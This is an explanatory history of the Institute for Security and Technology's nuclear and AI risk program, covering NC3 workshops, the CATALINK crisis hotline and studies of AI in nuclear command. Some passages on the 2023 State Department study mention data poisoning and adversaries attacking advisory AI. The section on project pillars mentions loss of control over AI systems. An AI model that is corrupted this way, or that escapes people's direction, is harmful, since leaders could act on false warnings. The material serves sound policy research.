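# The Innovation and Catastrophic Risk program of the Institute for Security and Technology

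## Technology for Global Security and its first projects, 2017 to 2020

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a nonprofit think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area that works on the security problems new technologies create, mainly by bringing engineers and technology companies together with government officials and military specialists. Its name was Technology for Global Security until July 2020.

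Innovation and Catastrophic Risk was one of three pillars into which IST later grouped its projects by subject, alongside Future of Digital Security and Geopolitics of Technology. According to IST's *Innovation and Catastrophic Risk*, the pillar was meant to bring nuclear experts and decision-makers together with engineers from unrelated fields to find new approaches to nuclear crises and assess how emerging technologies affect nuclear strategy. It held mostly nuclear projects, and IST later added some of its AI projects. Since September 2026 the nuclear projects have belonged to the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology and Strategic Stability, one of two centers IST launched that month (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

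### NC3 and strategic stability

Much of the pillar's work concerned nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 covers the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state decides on, orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons.

When an American satellite detects what looks like a missile launch, radar operators check the reading, a warning center assesses it, and officers brief the president, who decides what to do. Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) estimated that this sequence takes 13 to 15 minutes, and that ordering and launching a response takes another four to eight. A missile fired from the other side of the world may take 30 minutes to arrive, but one fired from a submarine offshore may take only 10 to 15, so the first warheads could land before the president decides. Waiting could mean losing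 most of the country's missiles if the warning is real, but launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war. The American system produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week.

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. In the Cold War definition given by Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, neither side feels pressure to launch a preemptive nuclear strike during a conflict, and neither believes that the other will soon gain a first-strike advantage from new weapons. NC3 affects both conditions. A government that doubts its warning system, or doubts that its command links would survive an attack, has a reason to fire early instead of waiting when an alarm comes in. Gasser and colleagues add that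 specialists disagree about how well a definition made for two rivals fits a world of several nuclear powers that also compete in space and cyberspace.

### The founding

IST has given two dates for its beginning. In its 2026 announcement of the centers, it put the founding in 2017. In *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), the post that announced the new name, IST wrote that a small group of national security professionals and California entrepreneurs had set out "four years ago", which means 2016.

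The organization existed before 2017. Technology for Global Security (2016) announced a prize competition from Palo Alto on April 7, 2016, and its tax filings, reproduced in ProPublica's *Institute For Security And Technology*, point to an even earlier start. In 2016 the group spent $29,236 more than it took in and still held $23,553 at the end of the year, so it must have started the year with roughly $52,800. That is consistent with the 2015 formation date in Cause IQ's nonprofit database entry, *Institute for Security and Technology*. The group's work on AI began in 2017, which may be why IST now dates itself from that year.

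IST's *Key Advisors and Founding Allies* names four co-founders: Devabhaktuni Srikrishna, a former chief technology officer of the wireless company Tropos Networks; Suzanne Saunders Shaw, a television news anchor; Chris Boskin, a magazine publisher; and Peter Carpenter, a businessman and nonprofit leader. They drew inspiration from William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and George Shultz, a former secretary of state, who had both turned to reducing nuclear danger.

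Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, is not on the list of co-founders. Reiner was senior director for South Asia on the National Security Council staff under President Barack Obama. Reiner first appears as chief executive in the tax filings for 2019.

The 2016 competition, the Nuclear Security Grand Challenge, asked engineers to design a system that would let a country confirm, confidentially and at all times, that its nuclear weapons and materials were secure. Perry was to chair the judges, and the group hoped to raise $1 million in prize money by May 2017. The group's filings show contributions of $65,050 in 2016 and $188,238 in 2017, so it cannot have raised close to that sum itself. The projects that followed were cheaper. They brought specialists together for a day or two and published the results of the discussion.

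### AI and nuclear deterrence, 2017 to 2019

The first AI events covered AI in general and had little to do with nuclear weapons. According to IST's *AI and International Security*, the law firm Cooley hosted a panel in Palo Alto in February 2017 on how much of the excitement about AI was hype. In May the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted a workshop on AI's broad effects on society, including international security.

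The group turned to nuclear issues in 2018, when it worked with the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. On June 29, the two held a roundtable for researchers, investors and people from industry and civil society. The participants agreed that AI was not ready for military use and thought that claims about its ability to predict events were inflated. They also observed that a system which improved at one task did not improve at others, so nobody could foresee how it would behave in a war zone. They said that users could not follow how a system reached its conclusions, and that the pace of wartime decisions would leave people little time to intervene. They were judging the narrow systems of 2018. The point about unrelated tasks is much less accurate now that general-purpose models exist,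 but the worry about speed applies to more capable systems too.

A larger workshop at Livermore on September 20 and 21, 2018, took up deterrence directly. Its central question was whether the United States should change its approach to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability because of AI. Gasser and colleagues, who wrote the summary, record an argument about how AI could unsettle deterrence without going anywhere near a launch order:

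- AI improves surveillance, so a technologically advanced state can find an opponent's nuclear forces and hit them with precise conventional weapons.
- Better missile defenses, also helped by AI, might then stop whatever the opponent still had left to fire.
- The opponent, fearing this, puts its missiles on alert to launch as soon as a warning arrives, and relies more on mobile launchers that are hard to find.

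The participants did not think any state could yet carry out such a strike. But an opponent that believes one could has as much reason to put its forces on alert as if the capability were real, and forces on alert are more exposed to a false alarm of the kind described above.

AI could also make NC3 more dependable by sharpening the signals from early-warning radar and helping defenders spot intruders in military networks. The participants thought it highly unlikely that any leader would knowingly give a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They had little hope for arms control, because most AI has both civilian and military uses and inspectors would find it very hard to verify a ban. They disagreed about how important the subject was, with some holding that an AI arms race had already begun and others that people were exaggerating the consequences for international security.

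Gasser and colleagues concede that direct evidence on the strategic effects of AI was "in short supply", and their summary reports the views of individual participants. It is best read as a record of the arguments that informed people were making in 2018. The same is largely true of *AI and the Military*, the paper that came out of the two meetings on February 13, 2019. Its purpose was to distinguish the military uses of AI that might affect stability from those that probably would not. Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at the Livermore center, later drew on it for an article in the journal *PRISM* on the same questions for military readers.

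### Social media and early warning, 2018 to 2019

The Livermore workshops dealt with how AI might affect nuclear forces, and a second project looked at false information reaching the people who run those forces. Technology for Global Security held a one-day workshop on October 10, 2018, with three partners: the Nautilus Institute, a research group on security in Asia and the Pacific; the Preventive Defense Project at Stanford University, which Perry directed; and N Square, a collaborative that brings people from outside the field to nuclear problems. The MacArthur Foundation paid for the workshop.

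Six incidents in the Asia-Pacific region between August 2017 and January 2018 prompted this work. In some, social media amplified false alarms of a nuclear attack. In others, posts suggested that the United States was preparing to attack North Korea; one was a fake order to evacuate American civilians from South Korea.

The organizers started with fields where people had already studied online manipulation, such as gang violence and anti-vaccination campaigns. One presenter had found that 1,631 Twitter accounts sent more than two thirds of the antisemitic tweets aimed at journalists. The participants concluded that a small group could in principle target warning officers or a head of state in the same way. They then worked in teams on four imagined crises set in 2021: the United States and North Korea; India, Pakistan and a militant group; NATO and Russia; and China, Taiwan and the United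 States. Each team described how social media could push its crisis toward nuclear use and devised a "circuit breaker" to interrupt the escalation.

All four solutions included high-level contact between people who trusted one another, hotlines, and an impartial source of information about whether missiles were really in the air. The team on the NATO crisis proposed a new international organization solely to provide that information. *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018) had suggested an independent global early-warning system eight months before the workshop. Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, so the workshop's agreement with the essay adds little independent support.

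The study rests on the assumption that no commander would order a launch because of social media alone, and that posts could only tip a judgment that other errors had already pushed in the wrong direction. The organizers themselves said this assumption might be unsound. The four invented crises cannot show how likely posts are to tip a judgment in this way. IST's *Nuclear Early Warning Systems and Social Media Storms* also records a more practical finding that did not depend on the scenarios. A participant who worked for a large social media company said that if its staff saw something dangerous involving nuclear weapons, they "wouldn't even know who to call".

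### The NC3 meeting of January 2019

The most ambitious early project studied NC3 itself. On January 22 and 23, 2019, Technology for Global Security, the Nautilus Institute and the Preventive Defense Project brought fifty specialists to the Hoover Institution at Stanford, again with MacArthur funding. They included historians, lawyers, computer scientists, former officers and nuclear planners. The project's report, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), had four authors, including Reiner.

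Hayes and colleagues started from the observation that most knowledge of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) came from the Cold War and concerned two countries. By 2019 nine states had nuclear weapons, and they counted fourteen NC3 systems (fifteen in another passage), with no common performance standard. The problems differed by country. The United States had to replace a vast collection of decades-old equipment, while China was adding modern technology to a much simpler system. Outsiders could say little with confidence about North Korea's system. Hayes and colleagues admit that, because of secrecy, most research on NC3 can make only modest claims.

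Participants worried throughout about the complexity of NC3, since a system with more parts has more ways to fail in combination. The authors suggest that states may need to simplify NC3 to prevent accidents. They think AI, cyber weapons, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles could make NC3 more stable in some respects and expose it to new failures in others. They also call for urgent attention to arrangements that let one person order a nuclear strike with little or no consultation.

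The hardest part was getting governments to cooperate. They could in theory share safety technology, such as the electronic locks that keep anyone without a code from using a weapon. Participants reported that the United States had tried and failed to share these locks with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, and that the two sides had been unable even to discuss sharing them since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The report therefore recommends starting smaller, with informal talks among scholars, officials and operators from the countries concerned.

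The organizers planned to publish 29 specialist papers, and most of those that appeared came out weekly through the second half of 2019. Together, several of them describe how a conventional war could loosen control over nuclear weapons even if no government had chosen to use them. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press argues that a state which fears for its command links may take risky steps in a crisis to protect its arsenal. The Institute for Security and Technology also published James Acton's paper on one way such a fear could arise. Many satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an enemy who attacks them to win a conventional battle also damages the target's nuclear command, perhaps without meaning to. A threatened government might then give people further down the chain of command the practical ability to use nuclear weapons. Vipin Narang argues in his paper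 that every nuclear state does this at some point, but that states differ in when they do it.

In her contribution, Elsa Kania examined how China's military might use AI, cloud computing and quantum communications in its future NC3. She thought some of these technologies could make Chinese leaders more confident in their system, and so less inclined to act hastily, but that complex and untested technology could also raise the risk of miscalculation.

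### The podcast and the joining of the two subjects

Reiner and Hayes turned the meeting into a podcast, *The Fourth Leg*. The name comes from the head of US Strategic Command, who called NC3 the fourth leg of the nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. The first episode, *Grand Tactics and the Thin Skin of Civilization* (2019), came out on May 13 and featured Paul Bracken of Yale University. Most guests were nuclear scholars or former officials. Farley, in *Modernizing Nuclear Systems*, also lists Eric Grosse, formerly Google's vice president for security. The second season, which opened a year later with *Wake-Up Call* (2020), covered how leaders could talk to each other in a nuclear crisis. That subject grew out of an October 2019 meeting at Stanford, described in IST's *Last Chance*, and led to CATALINK, IST's design for a last-resort communication system.

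By then the organization was working on AI and nuclear weapons together. In November 2019, Reiner and a colleague, Alexa Wehsener, published an article on the value of AI in nuclear command and control in *War on the Rocks*, a defense website. According to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), they called for a more nuanced discussion of the subject. *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, IST's account of a much later project, traces that work back to the Livermore workshops and the 2019 meeting. The history supports this, though the 2017 events were about AI in general and the nuclear connection dates from 2018.

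### The relaunch of July 2020

On July 30, 2020, Technology for Global Security became the Institute for Security and Technology, giving growth as the main reason. Its annual revenue had risen from $55,050 in 2016 to $484,328 in 2019, and reached $691,948 in 2020. The organization had been a loose structure built around particular problems, and its leaders now wanted something more permanent. They also said that discussion between technologists and policymakers had seriously broken down, and that the COVID-19 pandemic had confirmed this. When they asked partners in industry, government and civil society in 2019 what they needed most, the partners wanted more venues they could trust, experts from beyond the usual circle, and someone to carry projects through to implementation.

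In July 2020 the new structure's three pillars were defined by function, and none was yet called Innovation and Catastrophic Risk. The Policy Lab was to do research and write recommendations. The Tech Works was to turn those recommendations into prototypes and other practical solutions, and the Network for Global Security was to maintain the contacts that both needed. A single project could pass through all three. The Policy Lab covered nuclear security and AI, along with cybersecurity and the effect of technology on democracy.

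## The pillar as a nuclear program, 2020 to 2023

IST began sorting its work by subject at some point between July 2020 and November 2022. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022), a report on hotlines, includes a description of the institute that already lists the three subject pillars. IST's online archive labels a December 2020 paper on the hotlines between the two Koreas "Innovation and Catastrophic Risk", but IST may have added that label later.

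Under the 2022 description, the pillar covered "technology-derived existential threats to society", which would include an engineered pandemic as well as a nuclear war. The pillar's own page was much narrower. It opened with the prospect of nuclear war, and all the aims it listed were nuclear. In May 2026 the page listed ten current and past projects, of which seven were about nuclear weapons, three were about AI, and none was about biology. Three of the ten had ended in 2019, before the pillar existed, so IST must have added them to it later.

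The pillar's main products between 2020 and 2023 were the CATALINK design and a study of AI in nuclear command, which IST wrote for the State Department.

### The problem behind CATALINK

CATALINK takes its name from "cataclysm" and "link". Eric Grosse, the former Google security executive, proposed the idea at the January 2019 meeting on NC3. Technology for Global Security, the Nautilus Institute and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security developed it at a workshop that October and published the design in May 2020 as *Last Chance*.

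They worried that a war could destroy the communications needed to end it. Armies plan to attack enemy communications early, and few planners consider how their own government would then negotiate with the other side. Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote in 1987 that the hotline between Washington and Moscow could work in a nuclear war only if neither side attacked the other's capital. A cyberattack could cause a similar problem without destroying anything, because leaders might stop trusting the network or the people who run it.

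Existing hotlines also connect only two countries each, according to IST, and some pairs of nuclear states have no direct line. CATALINK would connect all nine nuclear states on one system and leave the existing lines in place.

### How a message would travel

1. An official types a short text into the Puck, a small, rugged computer that does nothing else, and the Puck encrypts it.
2. The Broker, a component that does not appear in the 2020 design, chooses a route for the message.
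3. The message crosses the Resilient Omnifrequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS). This is a mesh network, in which each relay can pass a message to several others, so the loss of some relays does not break the connection. In peacetime it could use the commercial internet. In a war it could fall back on radio relays carried by ships or balloons.
4. The recipient's Puck decrypts the text and sends back a receipt.

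The designers estimated that all this would take about ten minutes if someone was ready at the other end. Governments could shorten the time by agreeing on a stock of messages and translating them in advance. Even so, a missile launched from a submarine offshore could land almost as quickly, so CATALINK would often be too slow to help once a missile was in the air. It would be more useful before a launch, or later, when leaders were trying to end the war.

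ROCCS would run all the time because an emergency network that sits idle is likely to fail when it is needed. Constant encrypted traffic would also hide when two leaders began to talk.

Getting adversaries to trust the same equipment was the harder problem. The designers wanted the Puck to be "open source down to the silicon", meaning that anyone could inspect the software and the chip design. They chose RISC-V, a public standard for processors, so that each government could have the chips made in a factory it trusted. They chose seL4 as the core of the operating system because its code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. Each government could pick its own encryption method, so none would have to rely on an American standard. Officials would exchange the secret keys in person before any crisis.

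A published design does not prove that a particular chip matches it. For countries that have no chip factory and would have to buy from someone else, the designers suggested a neutral manufacturer that outsiders could audit.

### From blueprint to adoption

The designers expected a first prototype to take a year and cost $10 million to $12 million. They hoped to launch the network after two years, with nine to fourteen states. The plan was ambitious, since the prototype alone would have cost many times IST's annual revenue.

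They also worried that governments would distrust a system that came from one of the large nuclear powers, and suggested that countries without nuclear weapons take the lead. They considered Germany the strongest candidate and also mentioned Switzerland. The German foreign ministry announced a grant in July 2022, and the Swiss foreign ministry also paid for the research. In January 2025, IST announced that the two would support CATALINK through 2027.

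Much of IST's published work under the project is research and advocacy. In July 2022 it published an atlas of the hotlines between nuclear states, and in January 2023 it published a paper on two ways to bring a system like CATALINK into use. *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) reported on a London workshop where diplomats and engineers examined the weaknesses of existing hotlines. A short film narrated by Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, followed in December 2025.

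In an undated joint article with the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, IST wrote that CATALINK had "gone beyond the conceptual stage" and that nuclear-armed states could now evaluate it. In July 2026 IST still called it a blueprint. In its accounts from that year, IST reports neither a working prototype nor a government that has agreed to adopt the system.

### Whether leaders would answer

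The main objection to CATALINK is that hotlines fail because leaders do not answer them, and a tougher line does nothing about that.

Lines sometimes fail even when both sides want to talk. Walker and Wehsener describe how President Vladimir Putin, worried by the raised alert level of American nuclear forces, tried to speak to President George W. Bush on September 11, 2001. Bush could not respond because the White House was struggling to reach him aboard Air Force One. In 1961 an accident broke the link between America's air defense headquarters and its bomber command, which was left wondering whether an attack had begun. CATALINK addresses accidents like these, as well as deliberate sabotage. But Walker and Wehsener also list institutional failures, such as a leader deciding not to pick up the phone.

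Steins (2025) gives two recent examples of the political problem in *Securing the Signal*, another IST report. China did not respond to American calls after the surveillance balloon incident of 2023. In Syria, the United States and Russia had a working line between their forces, but Russia began using it to make vague threats. Before one attack, the Russians warned the Americans to leave a position, and the Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians misread the reply and attacked anyway, suffering dozens of casualties. Both messages had arrived, so better equipment would not have helped.

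David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, raised the same difficulty at an IST workshop in Geneva in February 2026. According to IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), he stressed that a hotline depends on existing relationships and on people with the authority to speak, and that even the most resilient system fails if one party hesitates to respond.

IST's answer is to build habits and expectations around the lines. Steins proposes that governments agree on voluntary rules, such as staffing the lines at all hours and not using them for threats, and that they practice using the lines regularly, as the American and Russian risk reduction centers do with daily exchanges. The 2020 design had already called for rehearsals and an agreed response time. These measures would help much more with a government that is slow or out of practice than with one that stays silent on purpose.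 Steins writes that China supports better communication only after broader security conditions improve. The case for CATALINK is therefore strongest when both leaders want to talk but cannot.

The Geneva workshop also included an exercise about that situation, in which damage to undersea cables cut communications among four fictional nuclear states and further failures followed. Players found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from a technical fault. Some turned to social media and public speeches, which created new doubts about what was genuine. The exercise showed why leaders might want a reliable backup. Because the organizers wrote the technical failures into the scenario, it does not show how often broken equipment, rather than unwillingness to talk, would keep leaders from communicating.

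### The review conferences of 2022 and 2026

IST has promoted CATALINK at the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and the recognized nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. *IST at the 2022 NPT Review Conference*, published by IST, reports that Leah Walker argued at a side event for a resilient hotline among several states, based on CATALINK's principles. That conference ended without agreement. The next one also ended without agreement, on May 22, 2026, the third failure in a row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Three Strikes*.

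IST's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) presents the result more hopefully. Fifty countries backed a Swiss statement that credited crisis communication channels and other measures with helping to prevent nuclear conflict. A group that included the United States, Britain, Japan and Brazil called for "crisis-proof communication lines", and Mexico put crisis communication among its top four priorities. The draft final document also endorsed crisis communication.

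IST concluded that the political will exists. But these governments endorsed crisis communication in general, which does not commit any of them to joining a shared network. IST also conceded that the moment for a multilateral channel "may feel far off". It wants the nuclear powers to disclose the state of their current hotlines and set dates for fixing the gaps. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) continued IST's work that November and recommended political and technical measures to keep hotlines trustworthy.

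### The State Department study

The pillar's work on AI in these years stayed within the nuclear field. In February 2023 IST published *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie, Walker and Reiner, 2023), a study of how AI in NC3 systems could affect strategic stability when an opponent might attack or deceive the AI. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance sponsored the study. The bureau also commissioned *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) from CNA, a research organization. That study examined how the United States, Russia and China might use AI.

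Wehsener and colleagues considered four uses for AI: detecting an attack, advising leaders, choosing targets and transmitting orders. They expected AI in the United States to give people better information faster, but not to take over decisions. Russia's Perimetr, a system for ensuring retaliation after a nuclear strike, came closest to full automation, though people generally remained involved in operating it. Because of secrecy, the team learned little about France or Britain.

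They reviewed earlier research, held roundtables and two workshops, and ran a tabletop exercise. The participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, many of whom specialized in safety. In the exercise, they advised the leader of one of four fictional countries during a crisis. AI's role grew at each stage, from a limited first use to combining data, then advising on decisions, and finally targeting. At one point an adversary attacked the AI system giving advice.

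The players trusted human sources more than machines. They readily accepted a tool for limiting casualties but disagreed sharply about one that analyzed the risk of escalation. Some would leave AI systems running in a crisis to see how well they performed, but would not act on the results. Others wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems.

Wehsener and colleagues did not establish how large the gap in trust was. They also thought the results would have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew which questions to ask. Advisers in a real crisis might not include anyone with that knowledge, and so might be less cautious than the participants in the exercise.

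AI researchers and policymakers also misunderstood each other. The researchers used "explainability" for technical methods that show how a model reaches its results, whereas policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the result to them. The researchers doubted that some of the imaginary systems were realistic, but the policymakers could not judge whether they were.

Several of the risks the study named follow from this uncertainty about when to trust a machine. An attacker could corrupt the data an AI system relies on, a technique called data poisoning. Leaders might then act on a false warning, or ignore a true one because they knew tampering was possible. Participants also feared that automation would leave less time for decisions, and that governments racing to keep up with one another would skip testing. They wanted any AI in NC3 to give leaders more time to check for false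 alarms.

Like the participants at Livermore in 2018, Wehsener and colleagues saw little chance of a full arms control agreement. They proposed four groups of confidence-building measures, which are steps that states take to reassure one another:

- Governments could renounce or limit certain uses of AI, for example by requiring human involvement in launch decisions.
- Governments and companies could agree on standards for testing AI and using it responsibly.
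- States could improve hotlines and set up teams to respond to AI incidents.
- Officials could receive training in AI, and governments and companies could share what they learn.

The steps in each group ranged from easy to difficult. For instance, an official could make a public statement about launch decisions, or several states could sign an agreement. The difficult steps would need Chinese and Russian cooperation, and the paper acknowledged that both governments had largely avoided discussing the subject.

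Some of the other proposals had little to do with nuclear weapons. Participants suggested tracking purchases of computing power and increasing federal funding for AI safety research, which according to the study received less than 1% of the government's AI spending. IST later examined the nuclear questions further in a project with Longview Philanthropy.

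## AI projects inside and outside the pillar, 2023 to 2026

After the State Department study, IST took on more AI projects and placed some of them in the Innovation and Catastrophic Risk pillar. In spring 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology listed four current projects there. One was CATALINK, and the other three concerned AI:

- AI-NC3 studies how states might use AI in nuclear command, control and communications.
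- The Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator teaches nuclear policy specialists how AI systems work.
- The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force develops ways for AI companies to protect their models from the most capable foreign states.

Several other AI projects were outside the pillar, and the table below includes four. One is the AI Risk Reduction Initiative, whose web address placed it under Future of Digital Security. IST's *The Geopolitics of Technology* lists the other three.

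| Pillar | Project | Subject | Funder named by IST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | CATALINK | Communication in a nuclear crisis | German and Swiss governments |
| Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | AI-NC3 | AI in nuclear command | Longview Philanthropy |
| Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator | AI training for nuclear specialists | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
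| Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | SL5 Task Force | Protecting AI models from state attackers | Coefficient Giving |
| Future of Digital Security | AI Risk Reduction Initiative | Risks of general-purpose AI models | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| Geopolitics of Technology | AI Chip Export Control Initiative | Enforcement of limits on chip exports | Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) |
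| Geopolitics of Technology | AI Antitrust and National Security | Security concerns in antitrust cases against AI labs | None |
| Geopolitics of Technology | Religious Voices and Responsible AI | AI education through churches and mosques | None |
| Geopolitics of Technology | Energy FIRST | Energy supply during conflicts and crises | None |

IST's descriptions of the pillars do not fully explain this division. Innovation and Catastrophic Risk was supposed to cover existential threats from technology, which include nuclear war and could include the theft of a very powerful AI model. But according to IST's *2025 Annual Report*, the AI Risk Reduction Initiative also worked on loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control is at least as plausible an existential threat as a stolen model. The pillars also overlapped, since IST listed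 its two AI projects from 2017 to 2019 as past work of both this pillar and Geopolitics of Technology.

IST may have sorted projects by who ran them and what question they started with, though this is an inference. IST's *NC3* credits an "Innovation and Catastrophic Risk team" with an October 2023 meeting on responsible AI, attended by Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart, and an April 2025 workshop on AI in nuclear command. The pillar was therefore partly a group of staff who worked mostly on nuclear issues. The AI Risk Reduction Initiative began with the question of what happens when more people can get access to powerful AI models, a question closer to cybersecurity. The SL5 Task Force is the hardest to explain this way, because it had its own technical staff and did no nuclear work.

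### The first phase of AI-NC3

In November 2024, IST announced funding for AI-NC3 from Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on nuclear weapons policy. The project was to examine which uses of AI would make nuclear command safer and which would make it more dangerous, with a broader scope than the State Department study. *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024) named Sylvia Mishra, then IST's deputy director for nuclear policy, as the project's leader. Longview provided more money in December 2025. Neither announcement gives the size of the grant.

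The project's first large event was a workshop in Washington on April 10, 2025. Policy specialists, military officers and technologists worked through scenarios about how AI might change nuclear command over the next five years. IST prepared two primers for them and published both later that year. One explained the parts of NC3 that warn of an attack, support decisions and adjust targets. The other, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), described the AI already in use.

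Mishra and Reiner argue that nuclear command has used AI for decades, but that nearly all of it is narrow, with each system doing a specific task within fixed limits. Early-warning systems, for example, use rules to identify a missile launch in sensor data and pass the result to people to check. Many older systems are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Military planners have preferred these because they can predict and verify the results.

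The primer also describes newer uses of machine learning. The Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The data was previously kept in separate systems, so no one could view it all together. Other programs predict when equipment will fail or find mobile missile launchers in satellite images. Mishra and Reiner give no figures on how well any of these tools perform in nuclear command, so the primer is more useful as a guide to the technology than as evidence that AI has improved NC3. Its glossary was a sensible response to the confusion over terms in the State Department study.

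They expected much more capable systems within four or five years, which might combine many sources of intelligence and propose several courses of action in seconds. Such systems would be harder to verify than the old rule-based ones, and the primer lists several reasons armed forces might adopt them slowly. Developers do not yet know how to make AI reason reliably or resist deliberate deception, and they have little military data to train it on.

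Mishra and Reiner deliberately left out artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. This kept the workshop focused on systems that armed forces were likely to buy soon, but the project's first phase is therefore of little use for understanding the most capable systems, whose behavior would be the hardest to predict.

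American policy had already changed by then. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. In 2025 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

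IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports three conclusions from the workshop:

- Strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. Without them, miscalculation and accidental escalation become more likely.
- Policymakers, officers and engineers need war games designed for AI in nuclear command, so that they can test decision-support tools under pressure.
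- No existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of AI in military systems, let alone in NC3.

The third conclusion is the most serious, because a promise to keep a human in the loop does not help much if nobody can establish whether the AI advising that person is reliable. The second conclusion is reasonable, but IST has an interest in recommending such exercises because it designs and runs them.

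### The working groups

For the second phase, IST set up an executive committee and four working groups, which cover competition over AI, the views of different countries, the technical development of AI, and norms and governance. The committee first met online in November 2025, then met for a full day in San Francisco on April 2, 2026. Eighty-three people attended a plenary session in Washington on May 11.

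IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) names eight committee members from very different fields. Robert Kehler, a retired general, once led Strategic Command. Retired general Jack Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Peter Hayes and Elsa Kania, who contributed to the 2019 NC3 project, joined working groups.

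The committee helps choose the research questions, keeps in touch with senior officials and tests the recommendations before they reach decision-makers. This gives IST good access to the people who would have to act on its advice. But the committee is also reviewing work it helped shape, so its approval should not count as an independent assessment. Matthew Gentzel, a working group member, has also been a program officer at Longview, which pays for the project.

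In December 2025, IST said the intended audience included the governments of nuclear-armed states in general, and it wanted to build contacts among specialists in those countries. In June 2026, it listed only the Pentagon, American military commands, the National Security Council and leading AI companies. Advice to these readers could still improve American practice, but would not by itself give China or Russia any reason to adopt the same limits.

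IST promised final recommendations by late 2026. Brandon Cortino of IST's nuclear policy team wrote in *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026), published on September 30, that the team had discussed "emerging findings" at a Strategic Command symposium that summer. The final recommendations do not appear to have come out by early December.

### Whether human control is enough

IST wants to guide the adoption of AI in nuclear command through norms, codes of conduct and testing standards, with people remaining in control. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that keeping people in control would not be enough.

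Williams points out that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which affect what leaders believe about an opponent. A president could keep sole authority to order a launch and still depend on AI for the warning, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of options. If AI also speeds up a crisis, leaders may have to rely on it to keep pace, which would make it unclear how much control they really have.

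Williams proposes that every nuclear state carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews examine nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorized people could lead to nuclear use. They could find AI in places that nobody had thought of as part of nuclear command. A government could also carry one out without a rival's agreement.

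The two approaches are compatible, and some of IST's advisers share Williams's concern. Rebecca Hersman, a member of the executive committee, warned in IST's annual report about "AI creep" in systems close to nuclear command, including decision-support systems and systems that can deliver either conventional or nuclear weapons. Both organizations think that AI developers and nuclear specialists know too little about each other's work.

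Reviews would run into the same technical problem that IST's workshop identified. Williams notes that earlier reviews could assume engineers were able to test a technology adequately, which may not be true of AI. A government could therefore learn from a review where it was using AI without learning whether that AI was safe. IST's work on testing would help if it produces methods reviewers can use.

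Other specialists also see both benefits and dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable held that February with the Future of Life Institute, an IST donor and nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The participants saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in NC3, and discussed how AI tools could themselves reduce nuclear danger.

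### The AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator

IST had seen the gap between the two groups of specialists in July 2025, at an exercise in the Rocky Mountains described in the annual report. Leaders of AI companies and former senior officials managed a simulated crisis with the help of AI. The company representatives expected the officials to understand the tools and use them decisively. The officials replied that industry had the expertise, and that they found the tools unfamiliar and could not trust them.

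The Accelerator addresses the officials' side of this problem by giving mid-career professionals direct experience of how developers build, test and deploy AI. IST launched it in February 2026 with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. According to IST's *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, debates about nuclear policy were moving faster than participants could learn about AI.

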